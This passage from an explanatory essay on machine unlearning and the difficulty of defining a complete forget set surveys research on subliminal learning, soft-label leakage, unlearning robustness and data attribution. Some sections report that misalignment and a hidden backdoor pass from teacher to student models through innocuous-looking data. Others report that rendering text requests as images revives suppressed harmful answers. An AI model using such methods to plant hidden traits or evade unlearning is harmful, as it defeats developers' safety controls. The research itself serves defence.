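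Researchers have mostly studied instead whether unlearning with text also stops a model from answering harmful requests that come with images. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) found in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that it largely does. After they trained the language part of two LLaVA models on text alone, the success rate of one set of attacks that combined images with text fell from 76 to 8 per cent for the first model and from 55 to 2 per cent for the second. Including images in the unlearning data brought no benefit and took up to six times as much computing.

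Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested three designs and found that unlearning gave shallower protection than it first appeared to. A LLaVA model gave harmful answers to only 0.4 per cent of harmful images after unlearning with text, but still answered 13.9 per cent of harmful text requests after unlearning with images. When the researchers turned a written request into a picture of the same words, up to 58 to 69 per cent of the suppressed behaviour came back. Concentrating the unlearning on the parts of the model that mattered most for transfer cut this attack's success rate to nearly zero.

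Both teams trained their models to refuse, so a low success rate doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. They also varied how people asked rather than where the model had learned the answer, so neither result shows whether a model that had learned the gear setting from photographs would lose it when the manuals were deleted.

### What a retrained model would keep

An algorithm that edits the layers where languages share representations may remove a skill even in languages that the forget set doesn't cover. But because of the same sharing, a document in one of those uncovered languages can preserve the skill in English.

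Only the second effect matters for a deletion guarantee. If the developer leaves Turkish manuals in the corpus, a retrained model will learn the skill from them, so a certified algorithm must also leave the skill largely intact.

How much English speakers could get from the Turkish manuals depends on the languages of the question and the answer. Skow and colleagues found that learning facts in one language raised a model's probability of giving the right answer by an average of 0.82 when the question and answer were both in that language, 0.47 when only the answer was, and 0.09 when neither was. These averages cover many languages, some of which the models hardly know.

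A document in another language may also supply just one missing piece. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave Gemma-3-27B English questions that it could answer only by combining two documents. It scored 56 when both were in English and only slightly lower, 51, when at least one was in another language. This is only indirect evidence about combining facts learned in training, because the documents were in the prompt.

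Tests in English can easily miss what a model has learned from text in another language. Xiang and colleagues' Turkish-trained Qwen model scored 99 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones. Telling it to answer the English questions in Turkish raised the score by 33 points. A developer who accepted only English answers would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing, even though anyone with a translation app could have got much more out of it.

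## What if the capability did not come from documents?

A German manual or a repair video contains the gear setting, so a good enough search could find it. But a model can also pick up an ability from another model's outputs when those outputs contain no visible trace of it, or develop one through trial and error. Many developers now also train on textbooks and exercises that another model wrote. These contain what they teach, but the documents behind them are in that model's training data.

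### Owls in lists of numbers

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper models and to pass abilities from one model to the next. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that a student can also acquire traits unrelated to the data it trains on. The paper calls this subliminal learning.

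The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists, without giving it the instruction about owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been given the instruction had no comparable effect.

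Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Even after the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data, its student gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent for students of aligned teachers. A student trained on correct, carefully filtered solutions to school mathematics problems instead of numbers gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time.

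Nobody compiling a forget set would pick out these lists of numbers by reading them. A language model asked to spot the hidden trait in the data did no better than chance. Putting the same examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them had no effect.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step $\varepsilon\Delta_T$ that makes it more likely to name owls. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of slopes relating the model's outputs on input $x$ to its weights. The teacher's outputs on $x$ now differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta_T$. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, averaged over whatever inputs it trains on, its weights move in the direction

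$$\Delta_S \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

so that

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the product is zero, a small enough step also makes the student more likely to name owls, whatever the inputs were about.

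A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Suppose the tendency to name owls is $a$, the number output is $a+b$, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher on owls raises $a$ to 0.1, so its number output also becomes 0.1. A student learning to match that number raises both weights equally and stops at 0.05 each. Its number output then matches the teacher's exactly, and it has half the teacher's tendency to name owls.

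If the two models start from different weights, that accounts for most of the difference between their outputs, and the teacher's extra training has almost no effect on the student's training step. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights, passed preferences to each other, but the other pairs of different models didn't do so reliably. The experiments broke the theorem's assumptions, since the students took many steps and trained on sampled, filtered text, so the theorem can't predict how large the effect will be.

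Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a simpler description of what the student learns. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Some instructions produced a shift that didn't change the model's answers when the researchers added it directly, and the traits from those instructions didn't transfer to the student.

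### A fragile effect

Later experiments show that the transfer is easy to disrupt. Most of them used LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose size is called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At one rank, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 13 per cent with a blank one.

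Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that another trait grew more in the student than the teacher's own trait did in 75.3 per cent of their tests. A teacher told to love emerald, for example, could make its student favour green. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, found that traits rose and then fell during training. When they penalised the student for drifting from its original behaviour, mainly early in training, the average gain from number lists fell from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2.

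However, the effect also occurs without LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it by fine-tuning all 160 million weights of a model. They also found weaker transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. The table compares students with the highest-scoring control, a student trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

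| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model therefore isn't strictly necessary, but without one the transfer is usually very small.

### Which lists of numbers are responsible?

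Tang and colleagues also ran a test relevant to forget sets. They counted how often the biased teacher opened its answers with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The resulting lists had no connection to their prompts and no meaningful order. On the 160-million-weight models, these lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer, though on larger models the figure was only 5 to 36 per cent. Where frequencies carry the trait, it makes little sense to ask which list is responsible, because the bias is in the collection as a whole.

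Influence scores would also work poorly here. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored each list by how much more probable it was under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. These scores correlated weakly, at 0.05 to 0.27, with how far training on a single list moved the student towards the trait. When the researchers sorted the lists into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. A developer might therefore find the worst batches, but only if it already knew which trait to look for.

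A complete forget set would have to include everything the teacher generated. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, argue that any data from a teacher with the trait will carry it, so they edit the weights instead. They fine-tune the same model on several datasets from one teacher, then subtract the weight change that all the runs share. This removed animal preferences with almost no loss of performance on the tasks, and nobody had to name the animal in advance.

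### Does it work for skills?

Knowing how to repair a gear hub is very different from preferring owls. The first evidence on skills came from a very small image classifier in Cloud and colleagues' paper. The teacher model learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student model trained only on random noise, learning to match extra outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning, but it still became good at recognising digits.

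*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 test of language models on a skill that couldn't have been in the pretraining data. The models had to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which turns four numbers into four others. The teacher, a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed 50,000 examples to learn this, and its predictions then explained 92 per cent of the variation in the outputs. The student trained on the teacher's continuations of word lists and its answers to ordinary requests, with all digits and task-related words removed. Its predictions explained 38 per cent. The best linear formula explains 27 per cent, so the student had also learned a little of the network's nonlinear behaviour. The effect was weaker in two repeats with other random networks.

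This worked only when the student could train on the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next words. A student trained on the text alone explained none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four numbers, which the original model almost never did.

Strengthening an existing skill was easier. The original model counted the letters in a phrase with 27.3 per cent accuracy. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to do this well, then fine-tuned a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. Training on text alone raised the student's accuracy to 44.1 per cent, or 59.8 per cent when the researchers fine-tuned only the attention layers, which isn't standard practice. A student built from a different base model, Nemotron, didn't improve.

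The same paper reports that a backdoor can transfer too. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt mentioned a woman's name. Students trained on its numbers answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned a woman's name, and never when it mentioned a man's. A search of the students' training data would have found neither names nor French. CodeTracer caught poisoned files because they resembled the unsafe completion, so it would have had nothing to match in this data.

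The letter-counting result is the more worrying one for deletion. Suppose a developer removes most of a dangerous skill from a model but leaves a weak remnant, then fine-tunes the model on harmless-looking answers from an earlier version that still has the full skill. Some of the skill might come back. This is a guess based on one simple task, and the researchers present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as a measure of how often it does.

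### Probabilities that give away other answers

Subliminal learning mostly needs a shared starting point. A second kind of leak doesn't. When a teacher answers a question, it computes a score $z_k$ for every possible answer, and these become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how even the teacher's probabilities are. With scores of 10, 6 and 2, the probabilities are about 98, 2 and 0.03 per cent at $\tau = 1$, but 40, 33 and 27 per cent at $\tau = 20$. A student trained on these "soft labels" learns the probability the teacher assigns to every wrong answer, as well as which answer is right.

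Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, asked whether soft labels for some memorised facts could reveal others. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 teacher on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a label picked at random from 1,000. The labels followed no pattern, so the teacher could only memorise them. They then trained student models on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and tested the students on the rest.

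| Share of sequences the student trained on | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Random guessing would get 0.1 per cent.

A simpler case shows how this is possible. Suppose a linear teacher model with 1,000 weights has memorised random yes-or-no answers to 1,500 questions. Each raw score it gives is one equation in its weights, so a student model given the scores for 1,000 of the questions can usually solve for all the weights. The student can then work out the teacher's answers to the other 500 questions, which it never trained on.

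Removing the dangerous questions from a distillation set may therefore not be enough. In one experiment with small networks, Behrens and Zdeborová removed every example of one class, and student networks could still sometimes recognise it. Removing that class from the soft labels of all the other examples hurt accuracy badly. A forget set would therefore have to include parts of the probabilities attached to harmless examples. For a language model, though, nobody can identify a single column of the probabilities that corresponds to knowing how to do something.

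The experiments used small models and artificial data, and the held-out questions had the same form as the training ones, so they are weak evidence that a student could learn about pathogens from a teacher's probabilities on cookery text. Keeping only the teacher's highest probabilities, a common way to save storage, may also prevent this kind of learning, since discarding the smallest values lowered accuracy.

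### Distilling after unlearning

Distillation can also help with deletion. A little fine-tuning usually brings back what a model has unlearned. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) addresses this by training a new student with random weights to imitate the unlearned model, its teacher. The student learns the wanted abilities but not the unwanted one. It copies only what the teacher does, so knowledge that the teacher has stored but no longer uses has no obvious way to reach the student.

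The paper's method, UNDO, uses less compute by starting from a copy of the unlearned model with partly scrambled weights. More scrambling makes the removal more robust but requires more retraining. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The main tests used artificial language and arithmetic tasks, but UNDO also made unlearning on WMDP more robust.

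Cloud and colleagues warn that this strategy might fail if teacher and student have similar base models. A student with fully random weights should be fairly safe from subliminal learning. UNDO's partly scrambled copy is a less clear case because it keeps something of the teacher's starting point, though its success against relearning suggests that the scrambling destroys enough of it. The work on soft labels raises a different worry, since memorised answers can leak through them even without shared weights. But the teachers in that work still gave the memorised answers when asked, and nobody seems to have tested how much leaks from a teacher that has stopped giving them.

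### A textbook with no author to ask

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a beginner's guide to gear hubs and adds it to a new model's training data. The guide gives the adjustment figure, so an ordinary search can find the guide. The documents the first model learned the figure from are harder to reach, because they are in that model's corpus.

Synthetic text of this kind can be a large part of a model's training data. According to Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4, an open-weight model from 2024, synthetic text made up 40 per cent of the pretraining mixture, and web pages rewritten by a model made up another 15 per cent. In Nemotron-CC, an open dataset from Nvidia released the same year, about 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. Phi-4's teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training data is private. Cloud and colleagues describe training on the outputs of a model's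 earlier versions, or of specialised or competing models, as routine.

The contents of the forget set depend on the aim. To remove the adjustment figure from the new model, the developer needs to list the generated guide and everything else in the new corpus that states or implies the figure. The original manuals belong in the set only if they are also in that corpus. The developer would also have to stop using the old teacher, or at least check its new output, because it could include the figure in the next textbook.

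Removing the influence of particular documents is much harder. If the romance novelists from the earlier example withdraw their books, a forget set would have to include every text that any model wrote differently because of those books. To estimate that influence, a developer would have to work out how removing a novel changes the teacher's weights, how that changes the text the teacher generates, and how the changed text alters the student. Errors in each estimate would carry into the next. The first step also requires access to another company's model and corpus.

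A deletion guarantee does not account for this history. The retrained model in the definition trains on the retain set as it stands, so a generated guide left in that set counts as an ordinary document, even if its teacher learned everything in it from the forget set. The teacher may also have inferred something that none of its own documents stated, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities. The source is then evidence scattered across the teacher's corpus.

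### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Imagine a simulator that gives a reward of 1 when a virtual bicycle changes gear properly and 0 when it doesn't. In a simple version of the method, an attempt $y$ with reward $r$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)$$

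where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the average reward. If a quarter of attempts succeed, each success pushes the model towards repeating it with a strength of 0.75, and each failure pushes it away with a strength of 0.25. No document explains how to adjust the gears. The developer supplies the task and the scoring rule, and the model produces the text it learns from.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds skills or makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success on one attempt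 therefore has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Yue and colleagues found that models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but that with enough attempts the original models caught up and solved more problems. They concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach, whereas distillation could add new ones.

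There are two good replies to this finding. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, point out that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models did better than the base models. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reports that after much longer training on more varied tasks, a model solved some problems that the original model failed however often it tried. The earlier finding is probably right for short training on familiar mathematics, but it doesn't set a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

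If later training only sharpens a skill, the pretraining documents remain a necessary source, and deleting them might remove the skill that later training would sharpen. If later training adds a skill, the documents may supply only common component skills, such as programming and planning, and a search for documents that teach the new skill itself would find nothing. Sharpening alone still matters for safety, because a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time is much more useful to an attacker than one that succeeds 2 per cent of the time.

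Attribution can still assign influence within such a run, provided the developer has kept the attempts and their scores. To a first approximation, and leaving out the correction for curvature, one attempt changes the log-probability of a right answer $q$ by

$$\eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(q)\cdot\nabla \log p_\theta(y)$$

Adding up these values gives a score for each task, and changing $r$ shows how much the scoring rule mattered. Failed attempts count too, because the model also learns from them, so a list of only successful attempts would be incomplete.

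But these scores describe what would happen if the developer skipped one update and kept every later attempt the same. In a real retraining run, the changed model would make different attempts from that point on and could rediscover whatever the developer had deleted. If the original model succeeds on 2 per cent of its attempts, a retraining run with 1,000 attempts would produce about 20 new successes to learn from. Deleting old attempts while keeping the simulator would therefore achieve very little.

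A forget set for this kind of training would have to list tasks, scoring rules, and any saved attempts that the developer might reuse. For a narrow skill with its own simulator, that list could be short, and compiling it could be easier than searching a billion web pages. A model that became good at finding security flaws through thousands of ordinary programming exercises would be a much harder case, because the list would have to include the exercises that made it a good programmer.

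## Is there one complete forget set?

Even when a capability comes entirely from ordinary documents in the corpus, there may be no single list of the documents responsible for it. The recall formula compares a forget set with $G$, the set of truly responsible documents. But when documents can substitute for one another, "every responsible document" has several meanings.

### Two manuals

Suppose two manuals each give the setting for the discontinued gear hub, and a model can learn it from either. If a developer deletes either manual, keeps the other, and retrains, the new model can still give the setting. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives both manuals a score of zero, even though they were the model's only sources.

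Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove that if data falls into groups of interchangeable examples, and every group has at least two members, the leave-one-out effect of every example is exactly zero. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports a similar result for evidence in a model's prompt. For 41 to 56 per cent of a selected set of questions, hiding one copy of a fact made it look unnecessary, although hiding every copy changed the answer.

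The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit differently. Imagine adding documents to an empty corpus one at a time, and recording how much each one improves the model when it arrives. A document's Shapley value is its average improvement over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all orders of the $n$ documents, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of documents before $i$ in that order. The function $v$ is 1 if a model trained on a set has the skill and 0 if it doesn't. With two manuals there are two orders. In each, the first manual added raises $v$ from 0 to 1 and the second leaves it unchanged, so each manual gets one half.

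*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) prefers the Shapley value because leave-one-out scores can give almost nothing to two copyright owners with nearly identical data. But the Shapley value is a poor guide to where a forget set should end. If $m$ interchangeable documents each teach a skill in full, each gets a value of $1/m$. With 1,000 such pages, each gets 0.001, and a cut-off at 0.01 would leave them all out. The Shapley value is also very hard to compute. *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. Here, each value of $v$ also requires a training run.

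### Four documents and two answers

Suppose the corpus has four relevant documents. Document A explains how to adjust the hub but leaves out the setting. B, a spreadsheet, and C, a wall chart, both give the setting. D is a complete guide. A model can learn the skill from A with B, from A with C, or from D alone.

To remove the skill, a developer has to delete D and break both other combinations. Deleting A breaks both, but if A stays, the developer has to delete B and C. The minimal removal sets are therefore {A, D} and {B, C, D}. Keeping any document from either set would preserve the skill, and neither set is more correct than the other.

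Database researchers have a useful way of describing documents like these. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) ask why a film database returns "Musical" when searched for the genres of films by directors named Burton. Tim Burton's *Sweeney Todd* is one reason, but deleting it doesn't change the answer, because David Burton and Humphrey Burton also have musicals in the database. With those two directors deleted, the answer depends entirely on *Sweeney Todd*.

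Meliou and colleagues call an entry an actual cause if the answer depends on it once some set of other entries has been deleted. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of the smallest such set. For *Sweeney Todd*, that set has two entries, so its responsibility is 1/3. The table applies this measure and the other two to the gear-hub documents.

| Document | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Responsibility |
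|---|---|---|---|
| A, the instructions | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| B, the spreadsheet | 0 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| C, the wall chart | 0 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| D, the complete guide | 0 | 7/12 | 1/2 |

Leave-one-out misses all four documents. The other two measures find them, but neither score tells the developer whether to delete two, three or four.

### The general form

Call a set of documents a teaching set if a model can learn the skill from it and no document in it is spare. The example has three: {A, B}, {A, C} and {D}. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the collection of all teaching sets. A forget set $F$ removes the skill exactly when it contains at least one document from each of them:

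$$F \cap T \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } T \in \mathcal{T}$$

Mathematicians call such an $F$ a hitting set. It is minimal if removing any document from it would leave some teaching set intact, and minimum if no other hitting set is smaller. {B, C, D} is minimal but not minimum, because {A, D} is smaller. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can find one in practice. A more basic problem for a developer is that nobody has the list of teaching sets the solver needs.

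Adding documents can take the skill away, but the hitting-set form assumes it never does. If a fifth document gives a wrong setting and the model learns it, deleting that document could bring the skill back. Sindlinger and colleagues saw something similar when their retrained model gained some facts after they removed text from its training data.

Under the same assumption, a document belongs to at least one minimal removal set exactly when it belongs to at least one teaching set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the equivalent result for the input features of a classifier. Suppose a document belongs to a teaching set. If a developer deletes everything outside that set, the model can still learn the skill, but if the developer also deletes the document, the model can't. Those deletions together form a removal set, and any minimal removal set within it must include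 the document, since otherwise the whole teaching set would remain in the training data. Conversely, deleting a document that belongs to no teaching set doesn't affect whether the model can learn the skill, so no minimal removal set includes it.

### Any 100 out of 1,000

The number of minimal removal sets can be enormous. In the puncture example, suppose any 100 of the 1,000 documents are enough to teach the skill and 99 are too few. Deleting 900 documents then leaves the skill intact, but deleting any 901 removes it. Every choice of 901 is therefore a minimal removal set, and there are about $7 \times 10^{138}$ of them. Each document belongs to some of these sets, so their union is all 1,000 documents.

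Recall now depends on which set counts as $G$. Deleting a list of 901 documents removes the skill. The list's recall is 90.1 per cent against the union, but it could be as low as 89 per cent against a different minimal removal set, which might share only 802 documents with the list. A list of 900 would score almost the same, but deleting it would leave the skill intact.

Thresholds like this seem to exist outside toy examples. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines an image generator's imitation threshold as the smallest number of pictures of, for example, Van Gogh's paintings that it must be trained on to recognisably imitate his style. Finding the threshold directly would require training a separate model for each number of pictures, which the paper calls impractical. Real thresholds are also unlikely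 to be as clear-cut as those in toy examples, because some documents contribute more than others.

### Why adding up influence scores doesn't work

Influence scores for single documents are usually extended to a group by adding them up. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, trace this practice to an approximation. In the original derivation, one document gets a little extra weight. Giving that weight to every document in a group $S$ leads, by the same steps, to an estimate of how the model's weights shift when the whole group is gone:

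$$\delta_S \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} u_i, \qquad u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

The next step estimates how this shift changes the loss on a query $q$. A first-order expansion treats the loss as a straight line near the trained weights:

$$\Delta L(q) \approx \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top \delta_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top u_i$$

This is just the sum of the single scores. The effects add up because the approximation is a straight line, and retraining has no such property. Heo and colleagues keep the next term of the expansion, which includes the curvature of the query's loss, $H_q$:

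$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top u_i + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} u_i^\top H_q\, u_j$$

The new term compares every pair of documents in the group. Where the loss curves upwards, a pair contributes a positive amount if deleting one document would push the weights in a similar direction to deleting the other.

Suppose a model has one weight, the query's loss has a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, and deleting each document shifts the weight by 0.01. For ten documents, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.005. For a hundred, they are 0.1 and 0.5. The simple sum therefore captures two thirds of the estimated effect for ten documents, but only a sixth for a hundred. If the model already answers so well that the slope is zero, the sum predicts no effect from deleting any number of documents.

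Heo and colleagues compared both formulas with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. For each combination, they built 50 groups of similar training examples, usually 400 per group, and retrained from scratch without each group. Adding the pairwise term improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in every case, by up to 0.67. TRAK scores, summed over each group, did about as well as ordinary influence functions. This is good evidence that interactions matter, though all the models were small and the researchers chose the groups in advance.

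They also used the formula to choose about 13,500 of 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on each of seven tasks. Choosing by the simple sum gave an average score of 57.3, worse than choosing at random (63.0), apparently because the top-ranked examples were too alike. Adding the pairwise term raised the average to 66.9. Someone choosing training data wants one good example of each kind, whereas a forget set may need to include every near-copy.

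### Beyond pairs

The pairwise term has a limit of its own, which the manuals make clear. Let $x$ and $y$ be the weights of the two manuals in training, from 0 for deleted to 1 for fully included, and write the model's skill as

$$v = 1 - (1-x)(1-y)$$

With both manuals included, the slope with respect to either weight is zero, so adding up the single effects predicts that deleting both will do nothing. The mixed second derivative is $-1$, and including it predicts the loss of the skill exactly. With three interchangeable manuals, the formula becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)(1-z)$, and the first and second derivatives are all zero when every manual is present, so the effect appears only in the third-order term. For a skill that any 100 of 1,000 documents can teach, the first nonzero term is of order 901.

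*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a related expansion to study when the influences of a group add up. A real model's loss usually changes more gradually than the skill in these examples, so lower-order terms should carry some information. But a formula that stops at pairs could easily miss the point where a capability disappears.

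Even with a perfect formula for the effect of any group, we would still have to choose which groups to test. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that testing every group of 10 out of 100 data points would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per group. Groups of 11 would take about four and a half years. Picking the most influential point, then the next, is faster but can miss the most influential group. In their example with five points, the three that together change the slope of a fitted line the most don't include the most influential single point. They have a fast exact method, but it relies on the simple algebra of quantities such as a regression slope.

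Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a text classifier's decision. In their test on tweets, using features from the language model BERT, the search returned a set for 90 per cent of test items, but retraining without the set reversed the decision for only 68 per cent. The sets averaged 569 examples, compared with 858 for a simpler version of the search, so many of the simpler version's sets were far from minimal. A single decision by logistic regression, the classifier used here, is also a much easier target than a capability of a language model.

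### Three definitions of a complete list

A developer could define a complete list as every document with an effect of its own, as one minimal removal set, or as the union of all the minimal removal sets. These definitions give very different lists in the toy examples.

| How a model can learn the skill | Documents with an effect of their own | Minimal removal sets | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| From either of two manuals | None | One, containing both | Both |
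| From A with B, A with C, or D | None | {A, D} and {B, C, D} | All four |
| From any 100 of 1,000 documents | None | Every choice of 901 | All 1,000 |

The forget set could be defined as the **documents with an effect of their own**. Leave-one-out retraining measures that effect, and influence scores are meant to approximate it. This definition gives one answer once the developer has chosen how large an effect must be to count. But almost any document changes the weights slightly, so a very low threshold would include nearly the whole corpus, while a higher one would drop documents that matter only in combination.

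Measuring small effects also takes an impractical number of training runs. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and deleting a document lowers the average by 0.01 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer would need about 157,000 runs with the document and as many without it. Rankings from single runs are too unreliable to use instead, because they can change almost completely with the random seed.

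A developer can find a **minimal removal set** by starting with a longer list of documents whose deletion removes the skill, then putting them back one at a time and retraining after each. If the skill returns, the developer deletes that document again. This takes one training run per document on the list, or more to average out random variation, and the result depends on the order in which documents are put back. With all four gear-hub documents deleted, putting A back first leads to {B, C, D}, while putting B and C back first leads to {A, D}.

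Yang and colleagues acknowledge that several different sets might reverse the same decision, and that the random seed may affect which set a search finds. Near a threshold, only some training runs would learn the skill from the remaining documents. The definition therefore needs a probability, such as "at most 5 per cent of retrained models have the skill", and the choice of probability affects which sets qualify.

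The union of the teaching sets is the closest match to the ordinary meaning of "every responsible document", and a fixed collection of teaching sets has exactly one union. For the simple kind of database search that Meliou and colleagues studied, a computer can find the union quickly because the database can reconstruct every combination of entries that produces the search result. A language model has no such record, so a developer would have to find the teaching sets through retraining.

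The union can also become far too large to delete. It includes documents that would matter only after almost everything else had been deleted, such as ordinary textbooks from which a model could deduce the missing fact. Random variation between training runs makes it larger still, because a document that completes a teaching set in only a few runs would arguably belong in it.

### One removal set may be enough

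A regulator doesn't necessarily need any of these lists. If the aim is a model without the skill, any removal set that works is enough, even if it isn't unique or minimal. Deleting {A, D}, {B, C, D} or all four documents would be equally acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues brought their model's cloze score down to chance without knowing which of the deleted documents were responsible.

This reply is correct and makes the problem much easier, but the developer still has to prove that the chosen set works. That means deciding what counts as having the skill, including when the model can reason in writing or answer in another language, and then testing models trained without the set. Because training is random, a few runs prove little. If ten retrained models all lack the skill, the share of such models that would have it could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Getting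 that limit below 5 per cent would take 59 runs in which no model has the skill.

A developer who plans to release a retrained model can avoid most of this, because only that model has to pass. But if the only way to show that a forget set works is to retrain without it, the developer has already done the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid, and the new model has nothing to unlearn. Testing the set on smaller models would take less compute, but a set that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

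The proof would also apply to only one corpus. If a developer deletes {A, D}, documents B and C remain, and if next year's web crawl picks up a new copy of A, the next model can learn to adjust the hub from A and B. Deleting all four would have prevented this, although a new copy of D would still bring the skill back.

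## Can unlearning succeed with an incomplete forget set?

A developer may not need a complete list. Retraining removes only what the developer lists, but many unlearning methods edit the finished model, and an edit can also remove what the model learned from unlisted documents. If making a model forget 50 pages about mending punctures also made it forget the other 950, the developer would need to find only a sample. Several experiments suggest this can happen.

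### Five per cent of the forget set

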